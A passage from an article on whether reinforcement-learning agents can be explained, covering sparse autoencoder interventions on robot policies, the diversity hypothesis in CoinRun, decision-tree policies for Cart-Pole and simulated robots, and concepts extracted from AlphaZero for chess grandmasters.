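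To avoid this problem, their later tests left the unreconstructed part of the activations in place and changed one feature at a time. The features were selected because their activity changed at key moments in the arm's motion, such as a grasp or a release. Removing one of the top five such features from OpenVLA's last layer lowered success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while removing a random feature had almost no effect. Removing a selected feature harmed other tasks about as much as the one it was selected for, so naming it after a single event, such as "grasping the bowl", would be too narrow.

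In the part of π0.5 that produces movements, removing almost any highly ranked feature reduced success to nearly zero, whichever ranking method Jin and colleagues used. They interpret this as a sign that this part of the model is generally sensitive to changes, not that the features have specific meanings. Gentler changes were more informative. Multiplying one feature, taken from a random sample rather than the ranking, by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and it completed the task in all 30 trials. The researchers say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

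Scores for autoencoders are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited a standard set of tests on language models. With some settings, two of the tests gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. Chanin also trained four similar variants three times each and computed 34 measures of quality. Only seven showed differences between the variants that were larger than the random variation between runs. Four of those measured how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations, which did not predict OpenVLA's behaviour.

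*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies such autoencoders to language models trained to play the board game Diplomacy. It notes that simple methods can match them at probing, and that randomised versions can get similar scores when another model rates how interpretable the features are. A plausible label and a good score are therefore reasons to run an intervention, not substitutes for it.

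### Does generalisation bring meaning?

Some training conditions may produce readable features without any special method. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues examined a PPO agent that played CoinRun. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found features that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws, which the game rearranges in each new level. They found hardly any readable features in the other layers.

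"Understanding RL Vision" proposed the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually develop readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as colours, objects or game rules, if and only if its training situations vary enough at that level. An agent that sees few game levels can memorise them, for example by using background details to count the steps to the end. An agent that sees many needs features that work across all of them, and these are more likely to match the objects people notice.

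To test this, they trained two agents for each number of training levels. Two researchers judged what share of eight features was interpretable, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. The table shows the average results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
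| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Overall, agents that did better at new levels were also more interpretable, but the two did not rise together at every step. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, agents became better at new levels without becoming more interpretable. The ratings were also noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the graphs, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

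The researchers checked some of their labels by editing the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed, so the agent did use the feature. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible instead, the unedited agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited agent must have had other ways to detect them. The feature also produced false detections. When the grey-blue agent crouched against a mottled background, the network classified it as a buzzsaw, and the network's estimated chance of success briefly fell from 94% to 85%.

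Later work supports parts of the hypothesis. Raileanu and Fergus's agents, described earlier, seemed to track the remaining steps in Ninja after training on 200 levels but not after 10,000. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 levels and found that the performance gap between training and new levels almost closed at around 1,000. In Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agents, the gap at 1,000 levels was still about 25 percentage points, so no single number of levels is enough in every case. The 2021 work measured performance but didn't examine whether the features became easier to read.

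Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents ignored the coin when it was moved from its usual place at the end of the level. The varied layouts they trained on had given them no reason to separate the coin from the end. Hilton and colleagues' agent also trained with the coin at the end, and it had a readable feature for coins that raised its estimate of success. We can't infer from that feature whether the agent would go after a coin placed somewhere else. Diversity in training supports an explanation only if it varies the particular relationship that the explanation relies on.

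### When the state is given

Tasks with readable observations can test whether state representation is the central difficulty in explaining agents. If it is, agents trained on these tasks should be easy to explain. Early explanation methods assumed readable features, which *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) notes are not available for agents that work from images. Many methods still need such features. For example, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) learns logical rules that describe an agent's behaviour, but the user has to define the terms used in the rules.

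Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task from the first section, fits the claim well because all four of its inputs have names. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied a trained network into a decision tree that scored 488 out of 500. Their pruning method removes the branches the agent uses least, as long as its reward stays high enough. It cut a tree from eight final branches to six without loss of performance. A person can read six rules about positions and speeds and predict what the agent will do.

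A slightly harder version of the task, in which the agent must also keep the cart near the centre, needs a longer explanation. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a decision tree that divides the problem into three cases. When the cart is too far to either side, the agent moves it back unless the pole is about to fall the other way. Near the centre, the agent's choice depends on a combination of the pole's angle, its rotation speed and the cart's speed.

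The approach works much less well on simulated robots, even though the inputs are still physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds. Ringer and Tokic allowed trees of up to 1,024 final branches. The tree for the running robot HalfCheetah scored 5,023 points, against 8,898 for the network it copied. The tree for the walking robot Walker2d scored 1,815, against 3,917. They think the size limit is probably the cause, but few people could follow even a thousand branches. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that extracting a tree becomes harder as the number of named inputs grows.

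These robots are evidence for the rival view that the policy itself can be too complicated to explain. But joint angles, although they have names, may be the wrong terms for a short description of running, just as SCoBots' decision trees got worse without explicit distances between objects. A much smaller tree might be enough if it could use a variable such as the phase of the stride. Nobody has shown this for these robots, so for now they count against the stronger version of the claim.

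In chess, the whole position is visible and every piece has a name, yet strong players often can't say why AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, chooses a certain move. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where they are attacking. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract the ideas behind such moves. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task, and assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. For each concept, they searched for the direction with the smallest sum of absolute values, ‖v‖₁, that met certain constraints, some based on move sequences from AlphaZero's search. Minimising this sum leaves v with few non-zero entries, which keeps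 the concept as small as possible.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and kept only those that contained information absent from human games and that another AI agent could learn and use. It then turned the concepts into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four found its preferred moves more often than before. Four people is a small sample, and a player may choose the same move for a different reason, although the grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves.

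The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the concepts. By the definition used so far, a component is semantically meaningful only if a person can name what it tracks. The chess result suggests that experts can learn to use a concept before anyone has a word for it, so people may understand a feature even if they can't name it.

Chess supports the centrality claim if "state" means the learned state, because the missing explanation was in AlphaZero's activations and the players improved once researchers had extracted it. If "state" means the facts of the situation, chess is strong evidence against the claim, because those facts were never hidden. Even the learned state is only part of the explanation. AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations before it moves, and Schut and colleagues needed both the network and the search to find their concepts.

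The same distinction applies to Sokoban. Bush and colleagues' agent received a symbolic board that listed what was on every square, so it had full information about the current situation. Explaining a push still required mentioning later pushes, which is consistent with the view that explanations must cover long-term consequences. But the researchers found those later pushes in the learned state, which held the agent's plan as well as its representation of the board. For an agent like this, explaining its long-term aims and reading its learned state are largely the same task.

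These results give the stronger version of the claim some support where an agent stores its plans in its activations, and less where the policy is a long list of reactions, as it may be in the running robots. None of these studies measured how much reading an agent's learned state helps people predict its actions. The study with grandmasters came closest, but the grandmasters were learning to play like AlphaZero from its moves and never saw the activations that produced them.
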